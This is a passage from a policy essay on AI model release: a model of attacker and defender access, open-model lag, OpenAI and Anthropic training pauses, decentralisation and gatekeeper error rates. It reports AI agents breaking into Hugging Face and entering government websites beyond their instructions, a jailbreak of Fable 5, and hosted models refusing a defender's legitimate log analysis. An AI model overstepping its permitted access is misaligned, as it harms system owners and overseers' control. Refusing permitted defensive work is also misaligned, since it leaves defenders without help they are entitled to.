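Commey proves that withholding gives attackers more access than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. The proof counts access over all future time and gives later years less weight. A group that has to find a substitute gets a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given it, where λ is the yearly rate at which it finds substitutes and ρ is the yearly discount rate. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, capable attackers get 73 per cent of that access and defenders get 67 per cent.

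Release favours attackers instead if defenders are quicker. When Commey sets the rates at 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for attackers at one year and 0.22 for defenders. Release can also favour attackers if the model is better suited to attack than to defence. At the baseline rates, release adds more for attackers at one year if the model is at least 28 per cent more useful to them than to defenders. The difference in Commey's baseline is about 16 per cent, so defenders still gain slightly more.

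### Casual misuse and lasting harm

A release that helps defenders more than capable attackers can still be a mistake, because it also reaches people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Commey treats these people as having almost no chance of finding a substitute, since they won't steal weights or train a copy, so release gives them nearly the whole capability.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a capable attacker's. At one year, release has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. If casual attackers gain a full unit, they would cancel that benefit by doing only 11 per cent as much harm with it as capable attackers would.

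Commey also counts a one-off penalty against each open release for harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights. If this penalty is large enough, withholding is better even if capable attackers find substitutes almost immediately.

Commey uses these quantities to compare four policies, first with the baseline numbers and then in 2,048 scenarios that vary thirteen of the inputs. The scores are negative because they include harm, so the score closest to zero is best.

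| Policy | Baseline score | Best in | Tends to win when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.46 | 18% of scenarios | Casual misuse is severe and attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.07 | 31% | Casual misuse is fairly high but wide defensive use is valuable |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | Casual misuse is moderate |
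| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | There is hardly any casual misuse |

Safeguards are valuable in this comparison even though Commey assumes that capable attackers remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62 per cent of casual misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. If hardly anyone would misuse the model casually, the safeguards mostly hinder defenders.

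The percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they aren't probabilities. Wider ranges raise the share of scenarios in which restricted access is best from 18 to 32 per cent, and narrower ones cut it to 8 per cent. The percentages are more useful for comparing how much each input matters. Restricted access is best in 25 per cent of scenarios when capable attackers find substitutes slowly and 13 per cent when they find them quickly. Casual misuse has a larger effect, with restricted access best in 2.5 per cent of scenarios when it is low and 38 per cent when it is high. The objection that attackers will soon get the capability elsewhere therefore concerns the less influential input, unless casual attackers will soon get it elsewhere too.

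Commey's calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Often both are waiting for the same event, a rival's open release, which would also reach casual attackers, and this is the most important thing the calculation leaves out. Suppose that rivals publish an equivalent model after six months on average, a rate of 2 per year, and that capable attackers have private routes that add another 0.25 per year. At one year, release would add only 0.11 to the probability of access for capable attackers and 0.14 for everyone else. Withholding would make little difference by then, though it would have mattered a good deal in the first few months.

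Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a weaker model might help with part of an attack. The calculation leaves out the possibility that selected defenders leak the model, and it takes the harm from a catastrophe as given. Commey presents all the rates as illustrations, since nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders wait.

### How far open models trail closed ones

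The lag between closed and open models gives some idea of how much time a developer can gain by withholding a model. The most careful estimate for cyberattacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. One involves a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short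 tasks.

Some of AISI's methods probably overstate the lag, since its researchers did not try hard to get the best out of the open models. But the lag may also be growing again. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before those jumps. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, released in July, still trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

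Estimates for AI in general are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, using other organisations' data, and Mozilla's figure for September was about four months. No comparable public estimate seems to exist for biology. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's finding that a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3, a closed model less than four months older. But OpenAI made both models, so this is weak evidence of how quickly a rival catches up.

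A lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the average waits in Commey's baseline, but the two aren't directly comparable because a group may need more time to put a published model to use. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, and a government can buy those more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. Still, the lag suggests that a developer at the frontier can delay public access to a capability by months, while a developer whose model is no better than the best open model can hardly delay it at all.

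The length of the delay also depends on how many rivals are ready to release. Under Commey's assumptions, the rates for separate routes add up. If each rival would publish an equivalent model after a year on average, independently of the others, then withholding buys the following time:

| Rivals still willing to publish | Average time until one does |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
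| 1 | 12 months |
| 0 | No release |

If four rivals are willing to publish, persuading one of them to hold back delays publication by one month. Persuading a second adds two months, and persuading a third adds six. One developer's restraint therefore achieves the least when many others are willing to publish, and becomes more valuable with each rival that also holds back.

### Whether defenders can use the time

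AISI describes the lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag helps only if defenders finish some of that preparation in time. A model may find a software flaw in minutes, but someone must then write a fix, test it and get it to everyone who runs the software.

Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access has protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete their work at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance is

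μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline rate for attackers, 0.95. The faster defenders take about five months on average, as in the baseline, and the slower ones take two years.

| Public release after | Faster defenders succeed | Slower defenders succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 1% |
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 7 months | 63% | 20% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| Never | 72% | 34% |

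Moonshot waited eleven days between launching Kimi K3 as a hosted service and publishing its weights. This gave defenders little head start, because attackers could use the hosted service too. The table shows that, at four to seven months, working faster helps defenders much more than a longer wait does. Even if the developer never publishes, slower defenders usually lose to attackers who find another route.

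There is little evidence of what defenders have done with early access. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks the flaws people find with AI and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. According to Commey, the White House reported in the announcement that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and sorting flaws, but did not report how quickly anyone had fixed them. Commey lists the time between getting access to a model and having working protection among the quantities still unmeasured.

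An incident the same month showed that access to a hosted model isn't always enough. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents with hosted commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

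Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.2 clearly helped here. But the refusals came from the hosts' safeguards, which they can relax for people they trust. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with records that nobody can secretly alter. A developer that wants to withhold weights without slowing defenders probably has to offer a similar mode.

### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

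In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training some of their models. These delays were decisions about training, which come before any decision to publish a model's weights.

OpenAI slowed down first. Its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. It then resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold.

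In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. A few days later it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI wrote about pausing internal training once more on 18 November, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

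Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's delay public in an essay on 30 November. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

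Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. By those figures, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers by between an eighth and a quarter. It doesn't directly slow those developers down, although any that train on Claude's outputs would have to wait longer for the next Claude.

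If Anthropic delays a new Claude model to improve its safeguards, the delay can reduce risk even if other companies don't wait, because some of the danger comes from Anthropic's own model. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a serious accident with the new Claude from 5 to 2 per cent. That reduction is worth having whatever OpenAI or DeepSeek does, because an accident at one company doesn't make an accident at another harmless. If the only danger were that the public would gain a new capability, the delay would achieve little unless other companies also waited, because a rival could release a model with the same capability.

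Better security could also change who waits for a substitute. If theft made up 0.25 of capable attackers' baseline rate of 0.95, preventing it would lower their rate to 0.70, the same as defenders', and withholding the model would no longer favour attackers. Better security would help less if attackers could steal an equivalent model from a less careful company.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether either company gave anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that a whistleblower could expose Anthropic if its public account were false. In August, people reacting to OpenAI's pause suspected that companies might start blaming safety for disappointing training runs.

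Some of the accompanying measures appear to require substantial staff, computing or time. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

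OpenAI paused in August while its rivals were still accelerating and its investors wanted faster growth. Anthropic announced its own delay three months later, but Amodei attributes it to the company's standards, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's example influenced the decision. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Both companies now support some form of common restraint, though Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

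A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because the laboratory would fall behind without making the field safer. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, if each can verify what the others are doing. A pause in training would be harder to verify than a pause in release, because a data centre that has paused a dangerous run may look the same from outside as one that is still training.

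## Does decentralisation stop one actor deciding for everyone?

If the leading laboratories paused together, a few companies and whoever checks on them would decide how quickly everyone else gets new AI. Supporters of decentralisation want to prevent this by spreading the ability to develop AI so widely that nobody controls it.

### The case for spreading capability

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave one of the more careful versions of the argument in 2023. He accepts that AI could conceivably kill everyone and wants people to be unusually cautious with it. But he distrusts plans that give a few people enormous, secretive power and rely on them to use it well.

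Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders, and no ruler could watch everyone at once. Buterin thinks AI could remove both limits. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, dominate a country.

His alternative is d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The better people can protect themselves, the less they need an authority to decide who may have a dangerous tool.

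Buterin also ran polls asking whether people would rather let one party monopolise a technology too dangerous for general use or delay it by ten years. Respondents on three platforms overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever of three possible monopolists the question named. His followers aren't a representative sample, but their answers show that someone can oppose concentrated power and still accept restraint, provided it applies to everyone.

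Pluralis is more worried about who can afford to build models. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) points out that open models exist only because rich companies choose to give them away. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* predicts that these companies will stop giving models away once they need to recover the cost of training. Long doesn't expect falling prices to help. Standard Oil cut the price of kerosene from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years and ended up with a complete monopoly, partly because it controlled distribution. Large technology companies already control how most people would reach an AI model.

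Pluralis therefore wants the people who train a model to own it. Contributors would get shares in proportion to their work, with more for those who joined early, when the model might still fail. Users would buy single-use credentials from the owners, so the money would go to the people who supplied the computing. Pluralis also wants to guarantee public access, and compares being refused a powerful model to being refused the internet.

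Long also argues that if most schools use AI tutors built on a few models, the companies behind those models will shape what children believe about contested subjects. Long adds that a small country that could never afford its own frontier model could still contribute computing power to a shared one and get some say in its design.

Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which ran two of the earlier projects to train models over the internet, signed the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published. The letter argues for open weights but does not mention shared ownership. It argues that closed models are subject to breaches, misuse or failures that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them makes each one a single point of failure. With open weights, it argues, customers could keep control of their data and change suppliers, and many more people could look for flaws.

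The trend that worries all these groups is real. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that, unlike computers since the 1970s, AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. It warns that concentrated power could be the "default path", whether that power is held by a few owners or by the AI itself.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Six weeks before the letter, the US Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had shown how quickly a closed model can become unavailable. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and switched both models off that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

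The order gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had said that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration and said that it exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is the company's own account, and it had a reason to reassure its hundreds of millions of users.

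Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

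The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, and that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

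Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the episode made the letter's signatories reasonably worried about what the government might do to open models. The episode supports their argument about single points of failure, because one department, which may have been mistaken or vindictive, took a product away from people worldwide.

The same events also show that a developer can switch a closed model off and back on. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials seem to have feared, Anthropic could have contained it by switching the model off. When the order turned out to be unnecessary, or at least no longer necessary, the company restored the model. Anthropic objected more to how the government acted than to the power it used. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

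### Where Amodei and the letter agree

Google and OpenAI signed the letter a little late, and Anthropic didn't sign it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. He calls its strategy "regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) explains that he means frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

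Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never supported a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop attackers.

He also accepts much of the letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. Like the signatories, he wants targeted legal measures against improper distillation. Both sides accept that a developer loses control of released weights.

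They disagree mainly about who benefits when everyone has a capability. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely, and gives biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and sometimes fix it the same day. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case one rule for all open models would be a mistake.

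They also differ on testing. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation, but calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are close if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, but if someone has to suffer the harm first, protection will come too late for weights that are already public.

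Both sides have interests at stake. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, that companies such as Replit want cheaper models to build on, and that OpenAI may fear more government control over its releases. On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models.

### Withholding, sole use and imposition

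Much of the argument about "deciding for everyone" treats three different powers as one. A party may be able to withhold a capability from everyone else, use it while nobody else can, or impose it on everyone by making it public, so that even people who objected have to live with the consequences.

The Commerce Department withheld Fable 5. Buterin's five-person board would have sole use of the tools that kept it in power. Moonshot chose to release Kimi K3, and it made that choice for everyone who would have preferred the model to stay private, whether or not the release did more good than harm.

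| Arrangement | Who can withhold | Who has sole use | Who can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company has the only such model | The company or its government | The company or its government | The company |
| Five companies have similar models | All five together | Nobody | Any of the five |
| A network gives each participant the full weights | All participants together | Nobody | Any participant |
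| A network gives each participant one part | The owners, or whoever runs essential machines | Anyone who can assemble the parts | The owners together, by selling access |
| The weights are public | Nobody | Nobody | Someone already has |

As decentralisation gives more people the capability, it becomes harder for any one actor to withhold it from others or be the only one using it. But most forms of decentralisation also give each of those people the power to impose the capability on everyone else. The decentralists' complaint and the unilateralist's curse are compatible because they concern different powers.

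Public weights restrict sole use less than the table suggests. A company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a downloaded model than a university with eight, and it may also have a better model that it hasn't released. AISI estimates that open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, so the leading companies would have at least that long with models nobody else can download. Open weights also wouldn't prevent what Amodei fears most, an authoritarian state that trains a powerful model in secret and gives it only to its army and secret police.

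Sole use also complicates a common argument for caution, that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it. This is true if nobody uses the model in the meantime, but a company or state that does could gain enough military or political advantage to prevent anyone from reversing the decision. Buterin and Amodei both worry about such a permanent advantage, though Buterin is more suspicious of companies and Amodei of authoritarian governments. Amodei's proposed chip controls would help with foreign governments, but they would not limit what Anthropic or the US government did with a model they kept to themselves. A test before release might not either.

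### Which rule makes fewer mistakes

The one-of-N model gives rough rates for two mistakes: withholding a beneficial release (V* = +1) and imposing a harmful one (V* = −1). In the earlier example of five deciders with independent errors, a single decider makes each mistake 15.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote makes each 3.1 per cent of the time. If any of the five can act alone, the harmful release happens 57.8 per cent of the time and the beneficial one is withheld only 0.01 per cent of the time.

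To compare permissionless release with a single decider, suppose that harmful and beneficial releases are equally likely, and let a mistaken release cost 1 and a mistaken withholding cost c. Permissionless release does better if

0.578 + 0.0001c < 0.159 + 0.159c

which means that c has to be more than about 2.6. With twenty deciders it has to be more than about 5. Permissionless release beats a majority vote of the five only if a mistaken withholding costs about 18 times as much as a mistaken release.

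These results depend heavily on the share of releases that are harmful. If nine in ten are beneficial, permissionless release does better than a single decider unless a mistaken release is more than 3.4 times as bad as a mistaken withholding. Most published models are too weak to do much damage, so the decentralists are probably right about them even if the gatekeeper is honest. Their case is much harder to make for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, where a mistaken release could be thousands of times as bad as a mistaken withholding.

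### A gatekeeper with its own interests

That calculation assumes a single decider who wants what is best for everyone and errs equally in both directions. But a company that makes money from exclusive access has a reason to withhold good models, and so does a government agency under its influence. We can model this bias by assuming that the decider approves a release only if it estimates the value to be well above zero.

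| Gatekeeper approves | Harmful release happens | Beneficial release does not happen | c above which permissionless release is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates above 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.6 |
| Estimates above 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Estimates above 2 | 0.1% | 84% | 0.7 |
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.6 |

A moderately biased gatekeeper loses most of its advantage over permissionless release. If it approves only estimates above 1, permissionless release is better once a mistaken withholding does slightly more harm than a mistaken release. The table also leaves out any harm the gatekeeper does by using the withheld model itself, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for decentralisation. But however biased the gatekeeper is, permissionless release is still worse if a mistaken release does much more harm than a mistaken withholding.

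Capture can also make a gatekeeper too permissive. An agency that approves every release with an estimate above −1, because the companies it regulates are impatient to launch, would let through half of all harmful releases. Permissionless release lets through 58 per cent, so the agency would add little protection.

Voting doesn't fix a bias that the voters share. Suppose all five companies profit from keeping their models closed, and each supports only releases whose value it estimates at above 1. A majority vote would block half of beneficial releases. If any company could act alone, only 3 per cent of beneficial releases would not happen, but 11 per cent of harmful ones would go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues had this situation in mind in 2013 when they warned that conformity could hold a cartel together.

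The freedom to act independently works this well only if all five lean towards withholding. If one of them gains from publishing and will release at any estimate above −1, the chance of a harmful release rises from 11 to 54 per cent. Some leading developers build their business on open weights, so the real situation is probably closer to the second case.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a similar choice in 1986. They compared hierarchies, in which a project has to pass several levels of approval, with polyarchies, in which any of several parties can approve it. Csaszar and Eklund build on this work with an example of two people who each have a 50 per cent chance of approving a project. The project goes ahead 25 per cent of the time if both have to agree, and 75 per cent of the time if either can approve it.

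Permissionless release is a polyarchy. A company that needs approval from its own safety committee and then from the government is in a hierarchy. If these two approvers judge independently and each is as error-prone as the single decider above, a harmful release goes ahead only 2.5 per cent of the time, but a beneficial one is blocked 29 per cent of the time.

An industry can combine the two. Suppose any of the five companies may release a model, but each first needs approval from its own outside reviewer, who is as competent as the company and makes independent errors. The chance of a harmful release falls from 58 to 12 per cent, and the chance that a beneficial model goes unreleased is only 0.2 per cent. Both figures are lower than with a single gatekeeper, and nobody can withhold the capability alone.

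If one agency reviews all five companies instead, the figures are 9 and 16 per cent. A single agency stops slightly more harmful releases but blocks far more good ones, because each mistake it makes affects all five companies. Lobbyists would also have only one agency to influence. Amodei's mandatory tests could use either arrangement, and decentralists have good reason to care which one is chosen.

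If reviewers are separate, a company that doesn't like one reviewer's answer may look for a more lenient reviewer, as authors do with journals. Countries could limit this by agreeing which reviewers count and assigning them at random. Separate reviewers will also miss the same dangers if they depend on the same tests. Someone would still have to enforce the review requirement, and review wouldn't stop people from modifying weights that are already public.

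### Spreading capability without spreading the decision

Pluralis wants models to be "owned by the collective". It hopes that splitting the weights among participants will give wide access without letting any one actor release a model or remove its safeguards.

This does separate using a model from controlling its weights, at least if the operator can't assemble the full set. But it also brings back the power to withhold the model, because a network that serves it can deny someone access, while a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its makers later decide. Pluralis can't guarantee access for everyone and also let the owners refuse dangerous requests, unless the guarantee has exceptions and somebody decides what they are.

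The owners' votes would also depend on how much computing they supplied. Long notes that large data centres can join a decentralised run, so a technology company could buy a big share of the votes. The Bittensor dispute has already shown that a few people can hold a great deal of power over a network with many contributors. And because all the owners would earn more if more people used the model, their errors would lean in the same direction, and a vote wouldn't correct them.

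The curse would recur between networks, even well-run ones. If five unbiased owners vote on whether to offer a harmful capability, they wrongly approve it 3.1 per cent of the time. With five such networks, the chance that at least one approves it is 15 per cent, about the same as for a single decider, and with twenty it is 47 per cent. Pluralis wants anyone with a good idea to be able to start a new run, so the number of networks could be large.

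Buterin's experience suggests that decentralised groups find it particularly hard to say no. He advised Gitcoin Grants, where many small donors jointly decide how to share out a fund. After a row about grants to social media influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as increase it, and many participants hated the change. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond fairly to something harmful than to reward something good, which is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

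Buterin has nevertheless proposed a way to slow AI development everywhere at once. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarises his two suggestions for AI safety, legal liability and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. In his design, large AI chips would need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's on.

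That design fits the preference in his polls, because it would let a group withhold computing from everyone but give no member sole use of it. It would need a good deal of central coordination, since every major chipmaker would have to build in the control and governments would have to trust the bodies that held the keys. If all the bodies had to sign, any one of them could impose the pause alone by refusing, which is the veto version of the curse. Requiring only most of them to sign would reduce that risk. The proposal shows that spreading capability and sharing decisions are separable in principle, though the most successful decentralised projects so far have spread capability much more than they have shared decisions.

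### What would settle the argument

A decentralist who accepts the curse but still favours permissionless release has to show that withholding the models in dispute would do more harm than releasing them, and the benefits of weaker open models don't establish that. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, after hosted models had refused, is the right sort of evidence because it involves a capable model and a real defender. Many more cases like it would make the letter's claim about cybersecurity persuasive. But they would be weak evidence about biology, where decentralists would need to show that vaccines, air filters and DNA screening can keep up with what a model lets an attacker do.

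Supporters of decentralisation would also have to show that spreading a model limits powerful actors. A dissident with a model on a laptop is better off than one without, but a government with the same model and a thousand times as many chips may gain more from it. The most convincing evidence for shared ownership would be a network whose owners turned down a profitable but dangerous use and whose rivals then did the same.

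Supporters of a gate on release have to show that it would be reasonably accurate and cover everyone able to act. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. A gate that covered only American companies would mostly affect which country releases the model. A gate would also need limits on what companies and governments do with the models they keep. Otherwise, it would stop one actor from imposing a release on everyone else but protect those companies' and governments' sole use of their models.

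The gatekeeper's accuracy is the easiest of these things to check, because a government could publish its reasons for blocking a model and let outside experts test them. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for the Fable 5 order, and when it lifted the order, outsiders couldn't see what had changed. So they had no good way to tell whether the department had prevented a disaster or made a mistake.
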